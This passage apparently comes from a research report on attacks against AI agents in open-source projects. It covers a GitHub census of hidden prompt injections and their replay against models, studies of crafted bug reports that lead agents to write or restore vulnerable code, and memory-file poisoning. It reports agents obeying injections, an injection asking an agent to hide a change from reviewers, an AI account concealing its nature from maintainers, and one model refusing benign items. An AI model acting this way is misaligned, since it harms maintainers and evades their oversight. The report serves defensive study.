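Their census covers 142.7 million items. Two thirds of them make up the full set of public issues and pull requests from June to September 2026. The rest, which include comments, come from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and were posted between late August 2025 and August 2026.

Nakibly and Babo first tried searching for suspicious phrases. In one month of data, a list of 3,721 phrases produced 123 candidates after some filtering, and 116 were false alarms. Many came from people discussing or testing prompt injection, or who had written something like "new instructions" for an innocent reason. So the researchers looked for hidden text instead, whatever its wording. They searched issues, pull requests and comments for HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that GitHub doesn't display.

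About 4.9 million items contained hidden text, most of it mundane. Two language models flagged 13,141 of these as possible messages to AI agents. The researchers excluded 7,890 that consisted entirely of text from a project's own forms, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request, because the people who posted them hadn't written that text. They read each of the remaining 5,251 and confirmed 2,281 as messages to AI agents, or about 16 per million items searched. A second reviewer independently labeled a sample of 243.

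Manual reading changed the count of attacks in particular. The models had labeled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but only 32 were. They had also given a milder label to 11 real attacks. Relying on the models alone would have made the count more than twenty times too high.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent announces that it has taken an issue |
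| Steering what an AI writes | 374 | A request that Copilot write its review in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing contributors' agents | 345 | A notice that only a human may fill in a certain section |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | A fake instruction that asks a triage agent for its token |

Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it tries to make another party's agent act against that party, no matter who wrote it. A project is configuring its own triage agent when it tells the agent to skip an issue, but the same instruction from an outsider may be an attack.

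By this definition there was about one attack in every 3.3 million items. This is a lower bound, and the true rate may be much higher. The census leaves out visible text, so it would have missed an attack through a pull request title, as in one of Guan's demonstrations, or through an issue title, as in the Cline vulnerability Khan found. It would also have missed the Trail of Bits issue, which hid its text in another way. Comments are mostly missing too, because by August 2026 the archive held only about 2% of GitHub's issue volume. In the one common type of hidden text that the census does cover, friendly uses far outnumber attacks.

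The researchers also checked the README files, or introductory pages, of the two million most popular repositories. Maintainers write these pages, so an attack there would target visitors' agents. Four repositories contained attacks, but only two of the attacks were distinct, and the others were copies in renamed repositories. One was an instruction for any AI reading the page to buy a particular cryptocurrency. The researchers found no attacks in a further search of 250,000 recently created repositories.

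### Who the 43 attacks targeted, and why

Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues and four in pull requests. Seventeen addressed a project's triage agent, five an agent in a workflow and two a review agent. The other 19 addressed any agent that might read them. Nineteen of the 43 were on repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the search software company Elastic. In nine cases the text included names of tools or output fields that appear only in the project's public workflow files, so the attacker had studied those files first.

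The most common aim, in 19 attacks, was to get an agent to reveal secrets such as its token. Sixteen tried to use the agent for a side job. Eleven of those came from a single account, which posted the same issue in eleven of its own repositories on one day in June, demanding that agents follow the account and mark its repositories as favorites before fixing the problem. Eight attacks tried to forge the agent's verdict, for example by making a triage agent treat an issue as already checked. Without the eleven repeated issues, the complete part of the census contains 21 attacks in four months, about five a month, with no clear trend even as the number of issues and pull requests grew.

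The request to the small game bot belongs with the side jobs. The player used hidden text to ask the agent for an extra change, and to tell it to keep the change from reviewers and disguise it in the code if necessary. Only points in a game were at stake, but the player had found a legitimate channel into the project and used a real feature request as cover. The attack resembles a misleading request, except that the suspicious part was hidden, so a filter for hidden text would have removed that part.

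Some of the attackers were probably researchers. Six of the attacks sent data to services that security testers often use to prove that an attack worked, and several of the targeted companies pay rewards for such proof. Nakibly and Babo excluded 11 attempts that were openly tests and could do no harm. They counted the ambiguous ones because such services can receive real secrets and an attacker can easily claim to be testing. For this sort of hidden text, 43 is therefore probably too high as a count of criminals.

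The attacks mostly came from established accounts. Among the 35 attacks whose posting account still existed, the median account age at the time was 2.8 years, and only two accounts were less than a month old. This fits researchers working under their usual names, but it also fits someone using an old or stolen account. Apart from the repository owner, whose account posted 13 of the 43 attacks (mostly the eleven copies from June), hardly any of the attackers had a known history with the project. GitHub listed no association with the project for 29 of the other 30, and the remaining account no longer existed. Nothing in the census resembles Jia Tan's slow rise within a project, though a search for hidden text would be a poor way to find such a case.

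On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and readable. Someone had edited one, and eight had disappeared. The June account had deleted seven of those eight, all copies it had posted, and Microsoft's wassette repository was the only targeted project that had removed the attack. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, which takes an issue off the list of open work but leaves its text in place, so an agent that later searches old issues for duplicates may still read it.

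### Replaying the attacks against five models

Nakibly and Babo tested all 43 attacks on five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model played the kind of agent that the attack addressed, such as a triage agent or a coding agent, with short instructions typical of that job. It could ask to run a command, read a file, add a label or post a comment, but the tools were mocks that recorded the request without carrying it out. Each model received every item twice, once as written and once without the hidden text. An attack counted as successful only if the model took the requested action with the hidden text but not without it.

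| Model | Carried out the attack | Returned no answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 0 | 3 |

Four of the five models never complied. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, complied in eight cases, one of them only partially, for an attack success rate of 19%. Seven of the eight successful attacks were on triage agents. Luna followed half of the attempts to forge a verdict, but only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets and none of the attempts to give it a side job. A wrong label may look more like normal triage work than a request for a password does. Luna's result matters because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap model.

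Resistance can also keep an agent from doing legitimate work. Claude Opus returned no answer to about half of the items, so in a real project it would have left the ordinary part of those issues unhandled too. In six cases it returned nothing even after the researchers had removed the hidden text.

The zeros are encouraging but don't prove that these models are safe. Each model was tested once on each item, and a model that fell for one such attack in twenty would still resist all 43 about one time in nine. Only the first response was scored, so the test is weak evidence on attacks that need several steps, such as the game bot request, which called for writing and disguising a code change. The attacks were fixed texts, mostly from people who couldn't see how the agent reacted, whereas Levi's team succeeded by adjusting the wording. The short instructions only approximated those of the real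 projects, which may have had better or worse defenses. Isbarov and colleagues came closer to real conditions by running attacks in live workflows.

No model complied once the hidden text was removed. But every attack in the test was in an HTML comment, because the census had covered only those, and the scoring rule excluded any success without the hidden text. So the result shows that the hidden text caused the eight failures, but not how well filtering out hidden text would work against attacks written in visible text.

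### Forgeable markers in a project's own threads

Removing all hidden text would also disrupt the largest group in the census, the 1,519 messages that 178 projects used to coordinate their own agents. Some projects run several agents on one tracker and need to keep them from duplicating work. In one of these projects, an agent tries to claim an issue by posting a hidden marker with its name and the time, then waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The agent with the earliest marker gets the issue. Projects use other markers to instruct their AI reviewer on what to include in its report, or to record how far a change has come.

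This practice is growing quickly. Nakibly and Babo found 1.9 such messages per million new issues and pull requests in June 2026 and 10.1 per million in September. The number of projects rose from 11 to 69. Most of these projects are small and experimental. The median repository has one star (GitHub's sign of popularity), and five projects account for more than half of the messages.

Markers of this kind don't prove who wrote them, because they are plain text in a public thread and anyone who can comment can copy the format. GitHub records which account posted each comment, so an agent or script can check the author before it acts on a marker. If it checks only the wording, a stranger's marker has the same effect as the project's own.

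A false claim to an issue would only waste time. Forty-seven of the markers, in ten projects, are more sensitive because they record that a change has been approved, that it is ready to merge or that an agent has skipped a check. Someone who forged one could supply an approval that no maintainer or review agent had given. If a script accepts unsigned approvals, the forger doesn't have to persuade anyone, whereas the xz attacker apparently needed invented users to convince a person that others supported Jia Tan.

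Nakibly and Babo found no attack that copied a project's real marker, but they did not check whether the ten projects verify authors. In the closest case, someone opened an issue in Microsoft's agent framework with a fake note to the triage agent saying that the issue had already passed review. That person made up the note's format instead of copying the project's own hidden markers, which anyone could have read.

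## Can an ordinary-looking request lead an agent to write unsafe code?

All the attacks in the GitHub census hid text from human readers, and four of the five models on which Nakibly and Babo replayed them never complied. A misleading request contains no hidden text, so a model has much less reason to refuse it. The maintainer asks the agent to resolve an issue, and the agent makes the software unsafe by making the code change that the issue's author requested.

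An ordinary-looking request that leads an agent to write unsafe code is closer to what happened to Tarr than a hidden instruction is. Tarr knowingly gave right9ctrl publishing rights to event-stream, but he was wrong about what would follow.

Software projects get many honest requests to loosen a security check, because such checks sometimes reject legitimate input, and maintainers are sometimes right to loosen them. A dishonest request can read exactly the same. Whether a request is dangerous depends on what the code protects and who is asking. An agent can learn what the code protects by checking the code and the project's history, but it usually can't learn who is asking, and neither could Collin in 2022.

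### Three sets of crafted bug reports

Three research teams have tested how agents handle ordinary-looking requests that could lead to unsafe code. They worked on copies of real open-source projects, so no maintainer received a crafted report. Their agents take a bug report and return a patch, a set of code changes.

Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, used a small open model to write 51 bug reports about five well-known Python projects, including the web framework Django. They gave the reports to SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4. SWE-agent produced a patch for every report, and 46 (90%) did what the attacker wanted. Thirteen of the 46 only wasted effort, for example by making pointless changes that someone would have to review. Of the 38 reports with a security aim, 33 succeeded: all ten that tried to expose secrets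 in the project's test environment, ten of the 14 that asked for insecure new code, and 13 of the 14 that asked the agent to undo an earlier security fix.

The requests to undo a fix are the best test of the comparison with people, because a sincere user could make them. In the example the researchers print, the report named the publicly registered vulnerability that the fix had closed, so the agent had been told that the code was there for security, but it removed the fix anyway. It seems to have accepted the inconvenience as a good enough reason, without asking what would happen to the vulnerability.

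An experienced developer and a security specialist examined all 51 reports and found them plausible at first glance, but thought the attempts to expose secrets and add insecure code should have alarmed anyone with security knowledge. The requests to undo a fix and some of the time-wasting reports were harder to recognize.

In *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) looked for attacks that make an agent add a security flaw while still fixing the bug it was given, since a patch that breaks the project is unlikely to be accepted. They started from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs with tests that show whether a patch fixes them. Their system, SWExploit, rewrote each bug report so that it still described the real bug but also steered the agent toward the flaw. If the agent's patch lacked the flaw, the system revised the report and tried again, up to ten times.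 Across twelve combinations of three agents and five Claude and Gemini models, 69% to 83% of the patches contained the flaw, depending on the combination.

SWExploit adjusts its reports to a particular agent. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead gave every model the same fixed set of issues. They took 150 repair tasks from a related collection, SWE-bench Verified, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write five crafted issues for each, or 750 in total. The five issues each aimed at a different type of weakness, such as weak protection of sensitive values or code that lets an outsider run commands. In their scenario the attacker can only write an issue, which anyone with a GitHub account can do. They ran a simple agent on GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R. On average, 51.7% of the issues led to a patch that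 passed the project's tests and contained the intended flaw.

### What counts as a successful attack

The figures of 90%, 69–83% and 51.7% measure different things. Trad and colleagues define three rates, all as shares of the total number of attempts:

- The fix rate is the share of attempts in which the patch passes the project's tests.
- The injection success rate is the share in which the patch contains the intended flaw and the program actually uses the flawed code.
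- The attack success rate is the share in which both are true.

Suppose an agent works on 20 crafted issues. Fourteen of its patches pass the tests (a fix rate of 70%), 15 contain the flaw (an injection success rate of 75%), and 10 do both (an attack success rate of 50%). Chen and colleagues also report the share of correct patches that contain the flaw, which here would be 10 out of 14, or 71%.

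Their most striking result, 91%, is for this fourth figure. It came from Gemini 2.0 Flash in a setup that fixed only 11% of the bugs. It fixed about 33 of the 300 bugs, and about 30 of those patches were flawed, so the attack fully succeeded on roughly 10% of all the bugs. The highest rate of full success was about 39%, for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. An attacker needs the patch to look like a success, so a model that can't fix the bug is of little use to them.

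The last column of the table gives the results of all three studies on the strictest measure. Its first two values are calculated from the published figures. The first is a range because the published totals don't show how many of the patches that failed the tests were also successful attacks.

| Study | Models | Patch contains the flaw | Patch contains the flaw and passes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
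| Przymus and colleagues, 38 reports with a security aim | Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 58–71% |
| Chen and colleagues, 300 bugs | Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4 Sonnet; Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro | 69–83% | about 8–39% |
| Trad and colleagues, 750 issues | GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-R | 75–82% | 49–54% |

Even on this measure, the attacks succeeded often enough to worry maintainers who merge whatever passes their tests. The results from Trad and colleagues also suggest that the tests would hardly have helped maintainers filter out unsafe patches. With GPT-5-Mini, 82% of all patches contained the flaw, as did 83% of the patches that passed the tests. For the other two models, the two shares also differ by only about a percentage point. The crafted issues didn't make the agents noticeably worse at fixing the real bugs. GPT-5-Mini did better with the crafted issues than with the originals (64%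 against 55%), possibly because the crafted ones contained more detailed guidance.

### Why the rates vary so much between studies

Two of the teams also tested earlier attacks, which did much worse than in the original studies. Chen and colleagues adapted the method of Przymus and colleagues to their own 300 bugs and found the flaw in only 1% to 7% of patches. They got similar results, 0% to 8%, with a method from *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2025), which also studied patches that pass every test but contain vulnerable code. Trad and colleagues then reran SWExploit on 100 bugs and measured an attack success rate of 19% to 26%, about half the rate for their own issues or less.

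There are innocent explanations for an attack's lower success rate in another team's tests. Chen's team counted a flaw only if other code in the program called it, and the older methods often produced flawed code that the program never used. Trad's team used different models and had to reconstruct most of the SWExploit issues, because the published material included only the resulting patches for four of the five weakness types. SWExploit also works partly by adjusting to its target, and a rerun with fixed text leaves out that step. But a team also has more reason to improve its own attack than someone else's. The success rates seem to depend heavily on how well the attack suits the test, so none of them is a good estimate of how often an attack would succeed against a typical project.

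Selection also raises some of the rates. Trad's team first tried each crafted issue on a trial agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept it only if the agent inserted the flaw. If it didn't, Gemini rewrote the issue and tried again. The 51.7% is therefore the rate at which issues that had already worked on one model also worked on another. This may be realistic for an attacker who tests issues first, but someone who posted a single untested issue would presumably succeed less often. Przymus and colleagues kept every report they generated, so selection didn't raise their rate, although they had developed their approach on Django, one of the five projects in the test.

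### Would the planted flaws be usable?

A flaw in the code is only useful to an attacker who can reach it. Chen and colleagues used an automatic code scanner to check patches for flaws, then ran the patches with harmless test inputs to see whether the flaws could be triggered. Flaws could be triggered in 13% to 54% of patches, depending on the agent and model. The researchers call these figures a lower bound because they tried only a limited set of inputs.

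Trad and colleagues also ran the patches and confirmed that the flaws could be triggered under controlled conditions. But the flawed code took its dangerous input from settings on the computer running the program. A stranger on the internet can't normally change those settings, and someone who can often has a lot of access already. So their test is stronger evidence that agents will write unsafe code than that an outsider could exploit it.

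The undone security fixes are more convincing on this point. Each had closed a vulnerability serious enough for the project to fix and register publicly, and removing the fix brought the vulnerability back. The attacks on secrets in the test environment would achieve little where that environment is well isolated and holds no secrets.

### What tests and filters caught

A project's own tests were more useful against patches that undid security fixes than they were in the Trad experiment. Seven of the 14 patches failed the test suite outright, and three more caused additional failures, but no more than the project tolerates. Careful maintainers often add a test along with a security fix, which is presumably why removing the fix made tests fail. A rule against merging patches that fail the tests would have stopped half of these attacks, which were the most believable in the study, but none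 of the ten attacks aimed at secrets.

Przymus and colleagues also tried to catch the reports before they reached the agent. Their best filter asked OpenAI's o4-mini model whether a report looked suspicious or problematic. It flagged 24 of the 51 reports (47%), including only six of the 14 requests to undo a fix, and wrongly flagged three of 100 real issues from one of the projects. Ready-made safety filters did much worse. Two versions of Llama Guard, which looks for harmful intent, flagged nothing, and two versions of Prompt Guard, which looks for prompt injection, flagged three reports between them. A detector of harmful language did similarly poorly for Chen and colleagues, who explain that their issues contained no such language.

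The researchers point out that these attacks are much cheaper than the defense. Writing a report cost about three hundredths of a cent, checking one with the best filter cost about a quarter of a cent, and running the agent cost 87 cents. Nearly any project can afford a quarter of a cent per report, but it is harder to find someone with time to review the flagged reports and the resulting patches.

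Newer models were somewhat better at judging issues, especially with guidance. Trad and colleagues asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort crafted issues from ordinary ones. On average, the models were right 44.5% of the time with a short prompt and 62.3% with a description of the warning signs. Most of the issues in the test seem to have been crafted ones, so these figures mainly reflect how many of those the models caught. If the models saw all 750 crafted issues and the 150 originals, the published scores imply that with guidance they caught about 55% of the crafted issues and almost never flagged an ordinary one. A maintainer could use such a filter without many false alarms, but could not rely on it to catch crafted issues.

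The team then checked the finished patches with two code scanners, which look for known dangerous patterns. The scanners classified 39.4% of patches correctly on average, and models given the patch and the scanners' findings classified 55.4% correctly. When the models were also given the issue, accuracy rose to 65.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 75.8%. The issue helps because a model can compare it with the patch and check whether fixing the bug required the extra code.

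Many of the remaining mistakes happened because the requests looked ordinary. The researchers examined 600 cases in which a judge with all this information had missed an attack. In 359 of them, the judge took the harmful part for a normal bug fix or feature. In another 161, it looked for an explicit statement of bad intent, which someone trying to deceive a project is unlikely to provide, and found none.

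### Would a maintainer have merged the patches?

None of the three studies showed the patches to working maintainers, so nobody knows whether maintainers would catch the unsafe ones. The two experts who examined the reports from Przymus and colleagues thought a careful reviewer would stop most of them. But the experts were checking material from an experiment on attacks, and a maintainer reviewing a list of routine fixes has less reason to be suspicious.

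Chen and colleagues assume that the project merges patches automatically once the tests pass, or that the reviewer is careless. They defend this partly by pointing to the length of the patches, which averaged 764 lines. One reached 19,702 lines, which nobody can check properly, but a maintainer who had asked for one bug fix might well reject a patch that long without reading it.

A reviewer who reads the patch may still miss the unsafe code, because much of code review consists of checking that a change does what the issue asked for, and these patches do. To catch the problem, the reviewer has to question the issue itself, which may have seemed settled when someone assigned it to the agent.

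Automatic review could help. GitHub's Copilot reviewed the 51 patches and raised a security concern on 30. Some of these concerns were in low-confidence comments, which GitHub hides until someone opens them. Copilot's review and the best filter together would have stopped 35 of the 51 attacks, if someone had read every comment and acted on it.

### Evidence on newer models

No published study appears to have tested misleading issues from outsiders on the leading models of late 2026. The main results of the three studies come from models well behind those. The version of Claude Sonnet 4 that Przymus's team used dates from May 2025, and GPT-5-Mini was a small model even when it was new.

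To save money, Trad and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model from November 2025, only on the 206 issues that had fooled all three of the other models. The attack succeeded on 85.4% of them. Since the other models' rate on these issues was 100% by definition, the result doesn't support the paper's suggestion that better models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more faithfully. Opus was still far from immune. Even if it had resisted the attack on every other issue, the success rate would have been about 23% across the full 750.

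In a closely related test, *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) gave nine coding agents series of routine tickets that were harmful only in combination. Steinberg and Gal built 199 such series and attacked the finished software to check whether it was vulnerable. It was vulnerable in 53% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and 62% with GPT-5.4, the newest models in the test, and in 86% with GPT-5.3, the worst of the nine. The agents refused only twice in all these runs.

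When the researchers gave four of the same models a single request describing the whole change and its result, the share of vulnerable outcomes fell to between 0% and 20%, depending on the model. The Claude models mostly refused, and the GPT models mostly wrote a safer version. The models' defenses against writing unsafe code therefore seem to depend on the harm being visible in the request. When AI reviewers looked at the combined changes, they still approved about a quarter of the vulnerable ones.

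These rates don't transfer directly to public trackers. Steinberg and Gal assume an attacker inside the organization who can add tickets to its work list, and an agent that carries out each one. A stranger on GitHub would have to get a maintainer or an automation to accept every request. The researchers also discarded about half of their candidate series, most often because the attack didn't work reliably (about 45% of the rejections), so the rates don't describe ordinary tickets. But in both settings, the agent has to notice that acceptable-looking work leads to an unsafe result.

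For models from autumn 2026, the best evidence comes from an experiment with no attacker. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fill in missing code in real projects written in C and C++, languages in which small memory mistakes can create serious vulnerabilities. Each of the 20 pairs of tasks used the same request, but similar code elsewhere in the project was safer in one version than in the other. All five models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote less secure code when the existing code was insecure. The average difference was 35 percentage points.

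When the researchers asked the models to review their own vulnerable code, the models identified the flaw in about 70% of cases, so they often had the knowledge to avoid it. When asked to explain the code, they mostly answered that they had followed an example elsewhere in the project. Telling the agents in advance to be careful about security reduced the copying but didn't stop it. In an ordinary coding task, even a current model may not use what it knows about security unless someone asks it to check. A misleading issue doesn't prompt that check, because it presents the unsafe change as the work to be done.

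## Does a patient campaign work on an agent as it did on people?

When researchers gave coding agents crafted bug reports, a single report from a stranger was often enough to make them produce unsafe code. The xz attacker prepared for more than two years. Patience may therefore be unnecessary against many agents, but it could still help where a single report fails. The pressures on Collin built up over months, so how much patience helps against an agent depends on what the agent retains between tasks.

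| Weakness in people | Counterpart in an agent | Reason | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude for useful work | Weak | A new session has no history with the contributor, but a note about the author's record can sway some models | One direct test, in which leading commercial models hardly reacted |
| Fatigue | Only in long sessions | Each new issue gets a fresh start, but the person reviewing the agent's work still gets tired | Indirect |
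| Apparent demand | Plausible | Comments from many accounts reach the agent as one thread | None from issue trackers |
| Growing rights | Yes, through the platform | People grant the rights, and the agent's access rules rely on them | Vendors' documentation |
| Unreviewed places | Yes | Text in memory and instruction files affects later tasks | Experiments with planted text |
| Urgency | Partial | An agent has no deadline to fear, but the description of a change can alter its verdict | Experiments on AI code review |

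### An agent has no relationship to exploit

Suppose one account has already reported ten real bugs in the date-reading library. The maintainer will probably read its eleventh report with some goodwill. An agent starts work on that report with the issue, its comments and the project's instruction files. The earlier reports won't affect how the agent treats the new one unless one of those sources mentions them or the agent looks them up. Without that history, complaints about slow replies, like those Kumar and Ens sent to Collin, can't build up pressure over time either.

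But an agent with no history with someone isn't necessarily wary of them. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people asked other people's AI assistants to run commands, transfer data and fetch private emails. The assistants did most of what they were asked and disclosed 124 email records. They refused only requests that looked openly suspicious, such as one for their own configuration files. These assistants lacked the access rules that vendors build into coding agents, so the result doesn't show how Copilot would behave. It does suggest that some agents will immediately comply with a stranger, whereas Jia Tan had to earn a person's trust first. The lack of history also helps a pushy stranger who has already been turned down, because a maintainer would probably remember the encounter months later, but an agent won't unless someone wrote it down.

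An agent may also learn about an author's record from the material it reads. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested how this affects models that check code for vulnerabilities. They gave eight models 435 pieces of vulnerable C and C++ code and the fixed version of each. They attributed the same code either to a long-time contributor with thousands of merged patches or to a first-time contributor whose earlier contribution had been rejected. Five open models flagged 11 to 46 percentage points more of the vulnerable code when it was attributed to the newcomer. For GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was about one point or less.

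The newcomer label made the open models more suspicious but no better at finding flaws, since they also flagged more of the fixed code, by similar amounts. Most of the gap between newcomer and veteran came from this suspicion, and less from trust in the veteran. The newcomer's description also mentioned a rejection, so the test can't separate the effect of being new from that of having a bad record. A long record would help an attacker mostly by making them no longer look like a newcomer, and the commercial models that run most projects' agents seem little affected by whether a contributor looks new.

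### Agents don't tire, but their reviewers do

A project's agent can handle its hundredth issue of the day as carefully as its first, because each one gets a new session. But a single session can run long, and *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) notes that defenses for multi-turn conversations tend to weaken once an interaction runs longer than those used in training. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with 644 multi-step attacks in 28 simulated settings. The agents remained highly susceptible, and defenses designed for a single exchange did not protect them reliably.

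This only loosely resembles fatigue, because it depends on the length of one session, not on how many weeks the campaign lasts. Under the write-access rule, a stranger on a public tracker also has little chance to hold such a long conversation.

Although the agent never tires, the person who reviews its changes still can, and AI has made this worse. Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a database engine, and two related projects. *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) describes how the number and size of pull requests have overwhelmed him over the past twelve months. Some contributors opened more than ten in a day, so DataFusion introduced limits. When he comments on a change, he often gets what looks like an unedited AI reply within minutes. He used to give new contributors priority and now plans to concentrate on people who use the software. Where an agent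 writes code and a person approves it, an attacker could still benefit from a reviewer as overwhelmed as Lamb.

### Support from other accounts and pressure to hurry

If several accounts backed a request, as they did for Jia Tan, an agent would receive their comments together with the issue. It might treat five accounts asking for the same thing as a sign that people on the project want it, but no published study appears to have tested this on an issue tracker.

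The closest work concerns Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), five agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 read posts on an isolated copy of the network during routine background checks, and each then had to make a decision in an area the posts had covered. The paper argues that agents with this design can absorb what they read there and use it later without their owners noticing. However, the posts were about invented things, so the agents had no prior knowledge to check them against. A coding agent can at least run the code to see whether a bug that five people report is real.

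More evidence exists on how the description of a change affects AI reviewers. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) prepared pull requests that undid the fixes for 33 known vulnerabilities in 20 real projects. They submitted these pull requests to private copies of the projects' review systems, which used Claude Code or the review service CodeRabbit. Descriptions that presented the change as a security improvement or an urgent fix could bias the verdict, but standard phrases mostly failed and sometimes made the reviewer more suspicious. When the researchers had a model rewrite the description in response to each rejection, 32 of the 33 changes eventually passed. Without the descriptions, the reviewers again detected every vulnerability they had missed.

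These results are weaker evidence about the effect of hurry than they may seem. In the example the researchers print, the successful description offered a false proof that the change was safe, which resembles a forged certificate more than the push to update Debian. Persistence did help the attack, but it was a different kind from Jia Tan's. The researchers practiced on a copy of the reviewer, so the project's own reviewer saw only the final version.

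Newer models may also resist cruder attempts. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a separate study by Thornton in which misleading comments in the code had no significant effect on frontier models in a benchmark of 100 samples.

### Memory that lasts from one task to the next

Many agents now keep some information from one task to the next. Claude Code and Codex can edit their own instruction files, CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, to keep notes for later sessions. If harmful text gets into one of these files, the agent may treat it as guidance from its owner.

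Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, built a workspace for an invented software engineer and planted a harmful rule in one of the files that guide the agent. They then gave the agent an ordinary task and checked whether it followed the rule. The three rules they tested were to write code that would reveal a private key, to install an outdated package with known vulnerabilities, and to recommend a particular credit card. The table shows how often each model complied in ten trials.

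| Model | Revealed the key | Installed the package | Recommended the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 8 | 10 |

Each rule was in a different file, so the columns aren't directly comparable. But the two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, refused the obviously harmful rule every time and usually followed the one that looked like normal project setup. GPT-5.2 scored zero for the package only because it never ran the installation. It accepted the rule as legitimate, and in one case copied it into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace.

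The researchers also tested whether a rule became more or less effective over time. After the first task, they gave the agent an unrelated one, and then another that could trigger the same rule. Haiku wrote code to reveal the key in six of ten first sessions and in all ten later ones. Gadgil and colleagues explain that the first session had left the harmful code in the project, so the agent was less suspicious when it saw that code again. This is the nearest published counterpart to trust that grows with familiarity, although the familiarity came from the agent's own earlier work rather than from an outsider's efforts. With only ten trials, part of the rise from six to ten may be chance, especially since Haiku had complied eight times in the single-session test.

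Opus never revealed the key, but the rule was still in the file after all ten sequences. When Opus noticed the credit card rule, it warned the user and asked whether to delete it, which leaves the rule in place for the next session. If the user then switches to a cheaper model, that model could follow the rule. The Codex models usually replaced the rule about the key with a safety rule.

All this assumes that harmful text is already in the file. In early attempts, Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to use outside text to make an agent overwrite its own files. They describe these attempts as only an initial exploration, so the evidence for this difficulty is weaker than the evidence for what happens once the text is in the file. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports less resistance in another kind of memory. Outside content led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store false facts about their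 users, which could influence later answers and actions after the original text was gone. The two findings are compatible if outside text changes a model's standing instructions less easily than its notes about a user.

An agent's memory may also have an effect similar to gratitude in people. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) describes an attack called MemoryGraft, which plants false records of past successes in an agent's memory. Agents that learn from experience tend to repeat what worked before, so these records can lead them to repeat a harmful pattern. In a related attack, MINJA, someone who could only send the agent queries got misleading records into its memory. An agent that keeps notes on how it solved strangers' issues might be open to something similar, but neither attack involved a public tracker.

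Some of these places are easier to inspect than others. Reviewers can see when a pull request changes an instruction file in the repository, but notes that the agent's software keeps elsewhere don't appear in any pull request. Gadgil and colleagues mention a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious package altered Claude Code's memory across all of a user's projects, and Anthropic closed that particular route. Closed issues, and the markers that some projects leave in their threads, can also carry text forward.

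### Rights that people grant and agents rely on

Collin gave Jia Tan more rights step by step. An agent doesn't grant rights itself, but its access rules depend on the rights people have granted. Once a maintainer gives an account write access, that account can start Copilot or the Claude action, and the agent can't detect that the maintainer made a mistake. An attacker who wants this much influence over the agent still has to deceive a person, so the agent doesn't shorten this part of a campaign like the one against xz.

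Lower levels of standing are easier to get. On GitHub, an account counts as a contributor once a project merges a change from it, however small. A filter that ranks text by author association may then treat that account's issues differently from a stranger's, even if no maintainer decided to trust the account more.

Some projects now give outsiders no chance to build up such a record. MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that Flue and tldraw refuse outside pull requests and have their own agents write the changes. A newcomer to tldraw therefore can't earn standing with two years of useful patches, as Jia Tan did in xz. Where these projects still take issues from the public, the wording of an issue matters more, because it is an outsider's only way to influence the code. Other projects use teams of agents to sort contributions, fix bugs and review the results before a person merges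 them. Vercel, a web hosting company, built such a system for its AI SDK, a toolkit for AI applications, which had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests by late June.

### What a good record costs now

On 1 February 2026, someone created a GitHub account named Kai Gritun. Within two weeks the account had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, according to the security company Socket, as reported in Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests*. Projects including Nx, a widely used build tool, merged some of the changes without knowing that an AI agent had written them. The code met the reviewers' standards, and the agent discussed improvements with them. It then emailed maintainers to offer paid consulting, citing its merged work as a qualification. It revealed that it was an AI only when it wrote to Nolan Lawson, a maintainer who also works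 for Socket.

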